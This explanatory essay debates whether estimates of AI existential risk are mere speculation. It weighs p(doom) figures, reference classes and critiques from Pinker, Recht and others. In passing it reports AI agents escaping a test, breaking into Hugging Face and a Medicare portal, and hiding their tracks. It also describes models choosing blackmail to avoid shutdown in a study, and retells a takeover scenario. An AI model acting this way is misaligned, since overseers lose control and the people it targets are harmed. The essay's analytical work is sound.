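# Is AI existential risk mere speculation? Forecasting and policy for catastrophes that have never happened

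## What is being predicted, and what it means to call it speculation

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have debated it for well over a decade, and since 2023 current and former heads of AI companies have publicly estimated its probability at 10% or more. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past cases to count. Anyone who wants to use these estimates in policy, or to reject them, therefore has to explain how far they can be trusted.

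The argument reached the general public in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself. Two days later, Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views. Coxon was publicly backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

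Both were warning about future systems, not the models then on sale. Axios (2026) explained in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the fear is about systems that will soon be able to improve themselves, after which their makers may find them much harder to predict or control. But the warnings followed a summer in which, as Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped control during a test, broke into the technology company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks.

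Critics objected to putting a number on AI existential risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish a figure without evidence. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He noted that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks 10% is "not unreasonable", had also conceded that nobody really knows how to produce one.

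Other critics doubted the motive, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that academics with no company ties report similar worries. Coxon told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested. That is decent evidence of sincerity, but it is no evidence about the 10%, since an estimate can be accurate, or wrong by a factor of a hundred, whatever the motive behind it.

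### The vocabulary

Existential risk includes more than extinction. If AI systems permanently took power and left people alive but helpless, that would also be an existential catastrophe. Usage is loose, though. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's *P(doom)*, for example, is "more than 10%".

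A p(doom) is a *subjective probability*, a number expressing how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it is based on data or a model. Someone who gives a friend's marriage a 70% chance of lasting is stating one. People usually trust a probability more when it starts from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the event to help estimate its probability. For a passenger worried about tomorrow's flight, the class might be all commercial flights of the past twenty years. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred within that class, say, one crash in every five million flights.

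A *scoring rule* grades probability forecasts against what happened. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event occurs and 0.01 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 2.30 or 0.11, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity if the event occurs. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Both measures reveal little about a forecaster unless they are based on many forecasts.

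The remaining terms concern decisions. *Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Gowers's example, if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, or 0.001 times the world's population. A *tail risk* is a rare outcome at the extreme end of the range of possible losses, such as a hurricane that costs an insurer more than twenty ordinary years combined. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Harford retells a fitting story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether it would take the form of mainframes or of laptops and game consoles, so even an exactly correct forecast could have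 been useless to them.

### Estimates of different things

Newspapers and websites commonly list p(doom) figures together, although the people listed have often answered different questions. Shendruk attacks these figures but also lists them, from Altman at "more than 0%" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%.

Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that Hinton's usual range is for extinction within three decades. Amodei's 25%, which Axios (2026) quotes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. An anonymous alignment researcher gave two figures to the research group AI Impacts in its *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has published a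 set of figures, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents as a nested list.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next ten years | more than 10% |
| Hinton | human extinction | next three decades | 10–20% |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | 25% |
| Anonymous researcher | human extinction | by 2100 | 25% |
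| Anonymous researcher | permanent human disempowerment | by 2100 | 85% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | not stated | 22% |
| Christiano | most humans die | within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano | humanity irreversibly "messed up" its future | within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The anonymous researcher's estimate is 25% or 85% depending only on which outcome is being predicted. If a journalist asked Christiano for his p(doom), he could honestly answer 20%, 22% or 46%. These figures overlap. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. Two of the three figures also cover a period that begins when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and nobody knows when that will be.

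The time span matters about as much. If the danger stayed the same from year to year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would mean roughly 1.05% a year and would compound to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years would mean between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, so on this assumption his estimate is the lower of the two, even though his range looks higher. The assumption is crude, because many of these people expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but the two figures can't be compared without some assumption of this kind.

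Two estimates from the same person may not be comparable. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger once put existential risk from AI at around 80%. The newer figure of "more than 10%" doesn't necessarily mean Hubinger had a change of mind, because the old figure covered existential risk of every kind, while the new one covers only the death of everybody within ten years. Deadlines can also change in retelling. Shendruk gives Hubinger's as 2030, which is close to Coxon's, but Hubinger's phrase "the next decade", counted from September 2026, runs to 2036.

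### Three complaints in one word

People who call these predictions speculative may mean that nobody can test them, that nothing supports the probability, or that the event is too unlikely to bother with. These complaints need different answers, and they partly conflict.

Axios told its readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", which is nearly right. Hubinger's claim does name an event and a deadline, which is more than most punditry offers. But if humanity is alive in 2036, that won't refute a 10% forecast of extinction, which gave survival a 90% chance. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.01, and a colleague's forecast of 1% will score 0.0001, a gap far too small to show which of them judged better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Harford describes a partial remedy, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock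 in which AI forecasters also predict smaller AI disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives. People can check those predictions, but the results cannot show whether skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over to extinction.

The objection that the estimate lacks support is stronger. Gold points out that epidemiologists arguing over COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, and that AI extinction has "nothing comparable". Wright adds that nobody at the frontier companies has a formula for the odds. Hubinger offered no calculation with his post. The Next Web took his warning seriously in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but still reminded readers that such probabilities "are not measurements". These points undermine the precision of the 10% figure, but they don't show that the true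 figure is lower, because an estimate of one in ten thousand would lack the same kind of evidence.

Calling the risk negligible is therefore a separate claim that needs its own argument. The Next Web reports that some researchers put the probability at effectively zero because they think the field is not on course for the jump in capability that the warnings assume. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, similarly argues that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. These are claims about technology that could turn out true or false. But a critic cannot easily hold both that no one can estimate the probability and that it is tiny. Critics usually avoid this contradiction with a rule about the burden of proof, under which a danger counts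 as zero until somebody documents it. Such a rule may be sensible, but it is a policy, and its defenders have to justify it as one.

### How likely, how trustworthy, and what to do

The dispute involves three questions: how likely the catastrophe is, how far anyone can trust the estimate, and what people should do about it. People tend to confuse these questions when the risk is given as a single percentage, but answering one does not settle the others.

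Coxon and Hubinger roughly agree on the danger, but Coxon left the industry because of it and Hubinger stayed at Anthropic to work on the problem. Newport thinks today's kind of agent will not lead to superintelligence, but he wants the companies to stop amplifying their most dangerous agents and suggests that Congress might act. Gold distrusts the number but still thinks people should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be and, with stakes that high, wanted as many people as possible thinking about it.

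This confusion also explains part of the public reaction. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as a reason to act, just as they would want the aircraft grounded if Boeing's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

People take four positions on these questions. The first is that AI doom is a story rather than a forecast, a series of imagined steps that persuades by being vivid instead of by evidence. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) is a long reply to the psychologist's scepticism about the danger. The second position is that the danger may be real, but the estimates are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. The third is that extinction should be forecast like anything else, with defined outcomes, fixed dates and scores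 for the forecasters, and that the results should get the same weight as other forecasts. The fourth is that a loss nobody can reverse, or survive to learn from, calls for different rules, which allow action before there is a reliable probability.

Treating AI existential risk like any other forecast can give grounds for concern, although sceptics often invoke the idea to urge sobriety. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should dismiss low-confidence long-range forecasts and that existential risk distracts from harms already visible. But ordinary forecasting practice is to begin with reference classes, as Freitas-Groff (2023) did in *AI Reference Classes*. The starting probability of extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,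 depending on how one chooses and combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For a world of 8.2 billion people, those averages correspond to roughly 2.5 million and 330 million expected deaths. Freitas-Groff took the exercise as a "non-speculative case for concern", though most of the classes did not support a probability of doom above 50%.

The essay and the reference-class study both follow habits of good forecasters, but they differ on what should replace an estimate once someone has discounted it for being vague and far off. The essay in effect offers no replacement, whereas Freitas-Groff returns to the base rate. For AI, the base rate depends heavily on which past events one agrees to count.

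## The case that AI doom is a story and not a forecast

Critics who dismiss AI doom outright also argue from past cases. They point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times, often with great confidence, and that it has not happened. They put the AI warnings of 2026 in the same class as those prophecies.

The best-known of them is Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence in two ways. First, they assume that a very intelligent system would want power, but humans want power because of natural selection, and nobody has to build that desire into a machine. Second, they assume that enough intelligence can solve any problem. Pinker thinks of intelligence as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the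 world only by observation and experiment.

By 2023 Pinker had become harsher. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called the discussions "unmoored" from real AI, the history of technology and several sciences, and accused participants of piling "one dubious assumption after another" onto a couple of starting premises.

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought that debates with an audience vote reward zingers, and that people who wanted to bet should do so on verifiable predictions. He still called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied on October 6, and Pinker published a much longer essay on November 23.

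That essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with the last days of humanity as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and several co-authors published in April 2025. An AI named Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they spread to almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker understandably calls this a story, since it has a named villain and specifies how the villain kills people.

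Nobody, including its writers, expects events to follow that script in detail. Alexander holds a much broader belief, that AI will wipe out humanity with a probability that Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three. Rejecting the drones and the chemical spray doesn't settle whether that estimate is sound. Pinker also teases the scenario's writers because 2027, their "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away when he wrote. But that was their most likely year for somebody to build artificial general intelligence, and the killing in the scenario comes three years later.

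### Safety without doom

Pinker supports AI safety, by which he means roughly what engineers do with any product when they think about how it could hurt people and build in protection. He rejects AI doom, the claim that AI will defeat every such precaution and kill everyone. In Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he argued against the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people. He wrote that nobody would ever build such a machine, because no complex technology pursues one goal and ignores all other consequences. As an example, he pointed out that even his food processor has a safety guard.

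In practice, Pinker is less relaxed about AI than his rhetoric suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, has Rand tell Pinker and Alexander that they agree on nearly everything: AI is dangerous, and governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm. The summary is less fair to Alexander, because Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

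Pinker and Alexander's side disagree mostly about whether people can make AI safe by trial and error. Manufacturers put guards on machines partly because earlier machines had cut people's fingers. If small AI accidents come first, engineers can learn from them in the same way, and Pinker's distinction holds up well. Alexander's side fears an accident that leaves nobody able to correct anything. Someone who thinks this is likely will regard doom as a safety problem that differs from others only in allowing no second attempt.

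Other critics use the word "story" differently. The science writer Philip Ball cares most about who is telling it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has imposed this story on the public, helped by a long tradition of fiction about intelligent machines and by a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. Ball wants to fight the framing and considers the probabilities irrelevant. His argument helps explain why a junior researcher's resignation could cause such a panic. It is less convincing about where the idea came from, because his own list of earlier warnings includes Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and neither man was building AI for a company.

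In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, the political writer Michael Lind (2026) says there is no "one" AI, only a tool with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. He therefore thinks existing law, with some modifications, can handle the threats. He is pleased that President Trump and Lina Khan, an antitrust regulator under Biden, are on the same side. Khan had pointed out that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products.

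Lind is right that anyone predicting what "AI" will do should specify which systems they mean and what powers those systems have. But a hospital, a bank and an army may all be using the same model, so a flaw in it would not be confined to one sector. Liability also works only if there is still a court, and somebody to sue, after the damage is done.

### Failed prophecies

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht, who has taught a graduate seminar on the history of forecasting, compares AI doom with the overpopulation scare of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food within a few years. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added a computer simulation called World3, in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affected one another. Recht thinks people who forecast AI doom reason the same way: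 something is growing exponentially, exponentials blow up, and so everyone dies.

Ehrlich was wrong, mainly because harvests grew much faster than he expected. This counts against him because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would still have left billions of people to record it. *The Limits to Growth* is a poorer example of a failed forecast. It predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, so nobody can call it a failure before 2072.

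Extinction is a special case because nobody survives to record a correct forecast. Every prediction of human extinction that anyone can look back on was wrong, and this would be true however large the danger had been. Suppose humanity has survived fifty episodes in which somebody predicted its extinction. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of surviving all fifty would have been about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). An observer watching from another planet would therefore have good reason to think the true risks were much lower than 10%. The survivors can't reason so simply, because they could only ever observe that humanity had survived. Philosophers still disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival, but a list of failed extinction predictions is at best very weak evidence about the next one.

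The survivorship argument applies only to extinction. If people who worry about new technology generally exaggerate, their predictions of lesser disasters, such as an attack that kills a million people, will usually fail too, and people will be around to count the failures. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a doom forecast should accept being judged on the record of forecasts of smaller disasters.

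Alexander had already criticised the cruder form of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a thread which argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He answered with dangers that people had worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. To draw a rule from history, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. He adds that the fears about coffee had some basis, since kings and queens thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and organising there did contribute to the Glorious and French Revolutions.

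Alexander found the same flaw in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against overconfidence, but we can learn roughly as little about superintelligence from one wrong claim of impossibility as from one harmless drink.

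These arguments work well against anecdotes but less well against a proper count. Freitas-Groff attempted such a count in a reference-class exercise, and the resulting averages of 0.03% to 4% are well below Alexander's own estimate but much too high to treat the danger as fiction.

### A chain of assumptions

Pinker's complaint about dubious assumptions is basically about multiplying probabilities. If doom requires several steps, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Six steps at 50% each give a probability of about 2%. At 80% each they give 26%, and at 90% they give 53%. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of steps without estimating how likely each one is. A critic who wants to get six equally likely steps down to one in a thousand has to put the probability of each at about 32%.

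Some critics say they can't find the steps in the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community. (They work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.) The closest to such a text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which relies heavily on parables. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply, addresses the charge that the book contains neither clear premises nor a theory that data could falsify. It includes the comment that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an unfortunate quirk that harms the presentation but doesn't make the arguments less relevant. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it doesn't give a sceptic a list of steps whose probabilities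 could be multiplied.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did supply premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the danger up to 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
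| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

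Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then revised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Small changes in the individual probabilities can produce a revision that large. Raising just the two 40% claims to 60% would bring the total to 11.6%.

Splitting a claim into stages can also make it look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got 2%. Trump became the nominee within a year. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver later criticised his own forecast, and Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

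Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can understate the risk, partly because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, the usual safeguards have evidently failed, so Carlsmith's fifth step should look more likely than it does today. People are also reluctant to give any step 99%, so each extra step lowers the total even when hardly anyone doubts it. Someone who cautiously gives 80% to each of six steps gets 26%, but dividing the same story into twelve steps at 80% each gives 7%. A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Paul Christiano, for example, estimates a 22% chance of AI takeover but a 46% chance that the future is ruined in one way or another.

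The same kind of multiplication can also support the case for doom. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that humanity survives only if many things go right. If there are six of them and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of doom is 74%. This arithmetic is as sound as Pinker's, but the two men disagree about what happens by default. Pinker expects machines to do more or less what their makers designed them to do unless something unusual happens, and Soares expects them not to.

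Pinker's warning is still useful against vivid scenarios. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that contains it, even though the detailed story can't be more probable. Readers of *AI 2027* are at risk of this error, and writing out the steps is a good way to correct it. But anyone who multiplies the steps' probabilities and gets a low number should recheck the steps, especially if they gave every one a cautious, mid-range probability.

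### Fears and real machines

When Pinker wrote his book, the literature on AI doom did consist largely of thought experiments, because there were no systems capable enough to study. Since then he has repeatedly predicted what real systems would not be able to do, and Alexander has kept a list of those predictions.

It starts in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In 2022 Pinker and Alexander joined an email debate about whether larger models would keep improving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would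 get this right, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time of his reply, Alexander could point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

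Alexander's own argument is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off one day but sees no good reason to think it will stop just below human level. Pinker views intelligence as a mechanism with particular strengths, but Alexander replies that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for either. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates.

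The list is an opponent's selection, but it still weakens Pinker's forecasts of AI progress. Anyone who thinks Ehrlich's failures discredit later prophets of doom should be at least as troubled by a run of wrong predictions about AI itself. The list doesn't weaken Pinker's other arguments, though. Better models may still have no harmful aims, and a brilliant one may still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Someone could accept everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and put the probability of extinction at 1%. Doubting progress is no reason for calm either. Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that unreliable AI in many hands is dangerous whether or not superintelligence is close.

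Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces a podcast with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Safety researchers mostly reply that a system needs no such desire, because whatever its goal, it will usually be more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and most of the other models did so often. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment therefore shows that models can behave this way, but it doesn't indicate how often they will.

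The incidents of 2026 happened outside the laboratory. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws the opposite lesson to Alexander's side. He thinks the breach shows that the real danger is mundane, and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), also sees limits to what the rogue-agent incidents showed. On this reading, the companies gave software too much access and watched it too little, and the remedy is better security.

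How much such incidents should raise p(doom) depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Someone who starts at 5% and thinks the incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe should raise their estimate to about 9.5%, but if they think the incidents are equally likely in both, they should stay at 5%. Nobody has measured this ratio, so Korman can reasonably refuse to raise p(doom) at all.

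The incidents weigh more heavily against Pinker's food processor argument. He argued that engineers routinely build in safeguards, yet one of the world's richest AI companies failed to contain its own agents during a test. Poor security explains how the agents got into Hugging Face, but not why they went there or why they covered their tracks, which are the questions that worry alignment researchers.

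A break-in is still far from killing everyone. According to Robbins, Pinker sees a safeguard in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these voluntarily. A machine that killed its power engineers too early would soon stop working. *AI 2027* evidently accounts for this, because its AI builds its factories and solar panels first. Tests of language models can't show whether companies and governments would let it do so, because that depends on institutions.

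### Distraction and fatalism

Some critics object more to the forecast's effects than to its accuracy. Pinker argued in 2018 that a "drumbeat of doom" breeds fatalism, because people who think humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes him citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

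*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, reports that about half of respondents agreed with the grim statement. Almost 80% of respondents agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, so many must have agreed with both. Because the survey recorded opinions at a single moment, it cannot show whether warnings make people fatalistic or whether gloomy people find warnings easier to believe.

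The more common charge is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is doing now, such as discrimination by biased systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then reported how worried they were about different dangers. The doom headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, people cared much more about the immediate harms than about the existential ones.

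This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence about institutions. Legislatures can hold only so many hearings and newspapers have limited front-page space, and a survey that shows people headlines doesn't reproduce that competition. A single case, the aftermath of Coxon's resignation, suggests that concerns don't always compete this way. During the political response, Khan urged prosecutors to use existing laws against companies that release dangerous products.

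Torben Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), treat the distraction argument as one of three objections that appear constantly in the media but seldom get a rigorous academic treatment. They reconstruct it as a formal argument in order to assess it. Any version of it requires that concern about extinction takes attention or money away from present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's results cast doubt on this for public opinion. It also requires that present harms deserve the attention more, which depends on how likely extinction is. Moving some attention towards extinction would be sensible if the risk were 10%, but almost any attention would be too much if it were one in a billion. A critic who makes the distraction argument therefore still has to address the probability of extinction.

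Korman's complaint is narrower and more plausible, because it concerns the companies' own engineers. A laboratory preparing for a future godlike AI may neglect passwords and permissions today. But much of the work overlaps. Restricting what an agent can access and recording what it does helps protect against both a leak of patient data and an AI trying to escape.

### Forecasts or plans

Recht's most interesting charge is that doom scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts." He accepts that their writers have got a number of things right, but says they draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors. In his view, the predictions are therefore the targets of companies that are receiving trillions of dollars to meet them, and engineers with enough resources can change the world to fit a plan.

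This argument fits poorly with the comparison to the 1970s, because nobody was spending trillions of dollars to make Ehrlich's famine happen. If Recht is right about the plans and the money, then forecasts of rapid progress in AI deserve more belief than an ordinary extrapolation would. But he does weaken the inference that forecasters who were right about progress should also be trusted about extinction. Predicting that a company will reach its published target takes much less insight than predicting how the product will behave afterwards. Recht claims that the companies want their machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". They do say that they want to build superintelligence, but nobody plans to lose control of it, and the forecast of extinction depends on that loss of control.

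Two days later, in *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) wrote that critics like him offer diagnoses instead of forecasts. He recommends essays written before GPT-2, including one in which the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described the fear of an AI god as a way for engineers to avoid their unease about capitalism and concentrated power. Recht thinks predictions come true because people ignore the causes such critics identify. But a diagnosis also implies roughly what will happen if the disease goes untreated. Recht's implies that if money and authority keep flowing to AI companies, they will go on building what they have promised.

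Recht would rather argue about whether they should have that authority. He borrows from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who calls mathematical risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris". Once a decision looks technical, people without the approved expertise lose their say in it, even when it will change their lives. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes because each new study gives both sides more to argue about, until whoever holds power decides. This objection to p(doom) would apply even if the numbers were accurate. Other critics, such as computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that the numbers are far too inaccurate for governments to use.

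## The case that the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use the figures policymakers hear for the risk of AI extinction, because nobody has justified any of them. They do not say that AI extinction is impossible, and they accept that people can sensibly give probabilities for events that will happen once or never. They also do not object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them in private decisions.

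They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for evidence. They think people forget to do this with AI because most published probabilities come from some method, which makes a number seem more scientific than a warning in words. They agree that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, so their dispute is over whether anyone has grounds for that estimate.

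### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in basically three ways: by counting past cases, deducing the probability from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Somebody has to decide which drivers are similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution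 and accidents that killed many people at once. In their view, none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The comparisons allow a wide range of estimates, though "anything" is a bit strong. Freitas-Groff's ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes "reference class tennis", an argument that neither side wins. One side says that there have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none has killed everyone, so the base rate is roughly 0%. The other replies that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species has appeared and wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is roughly 100%.

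With a good model, researchers can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extend the relation between size and frequency to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can then use data from nuclear tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, there is no comparable curve leading from small failures to extinction.

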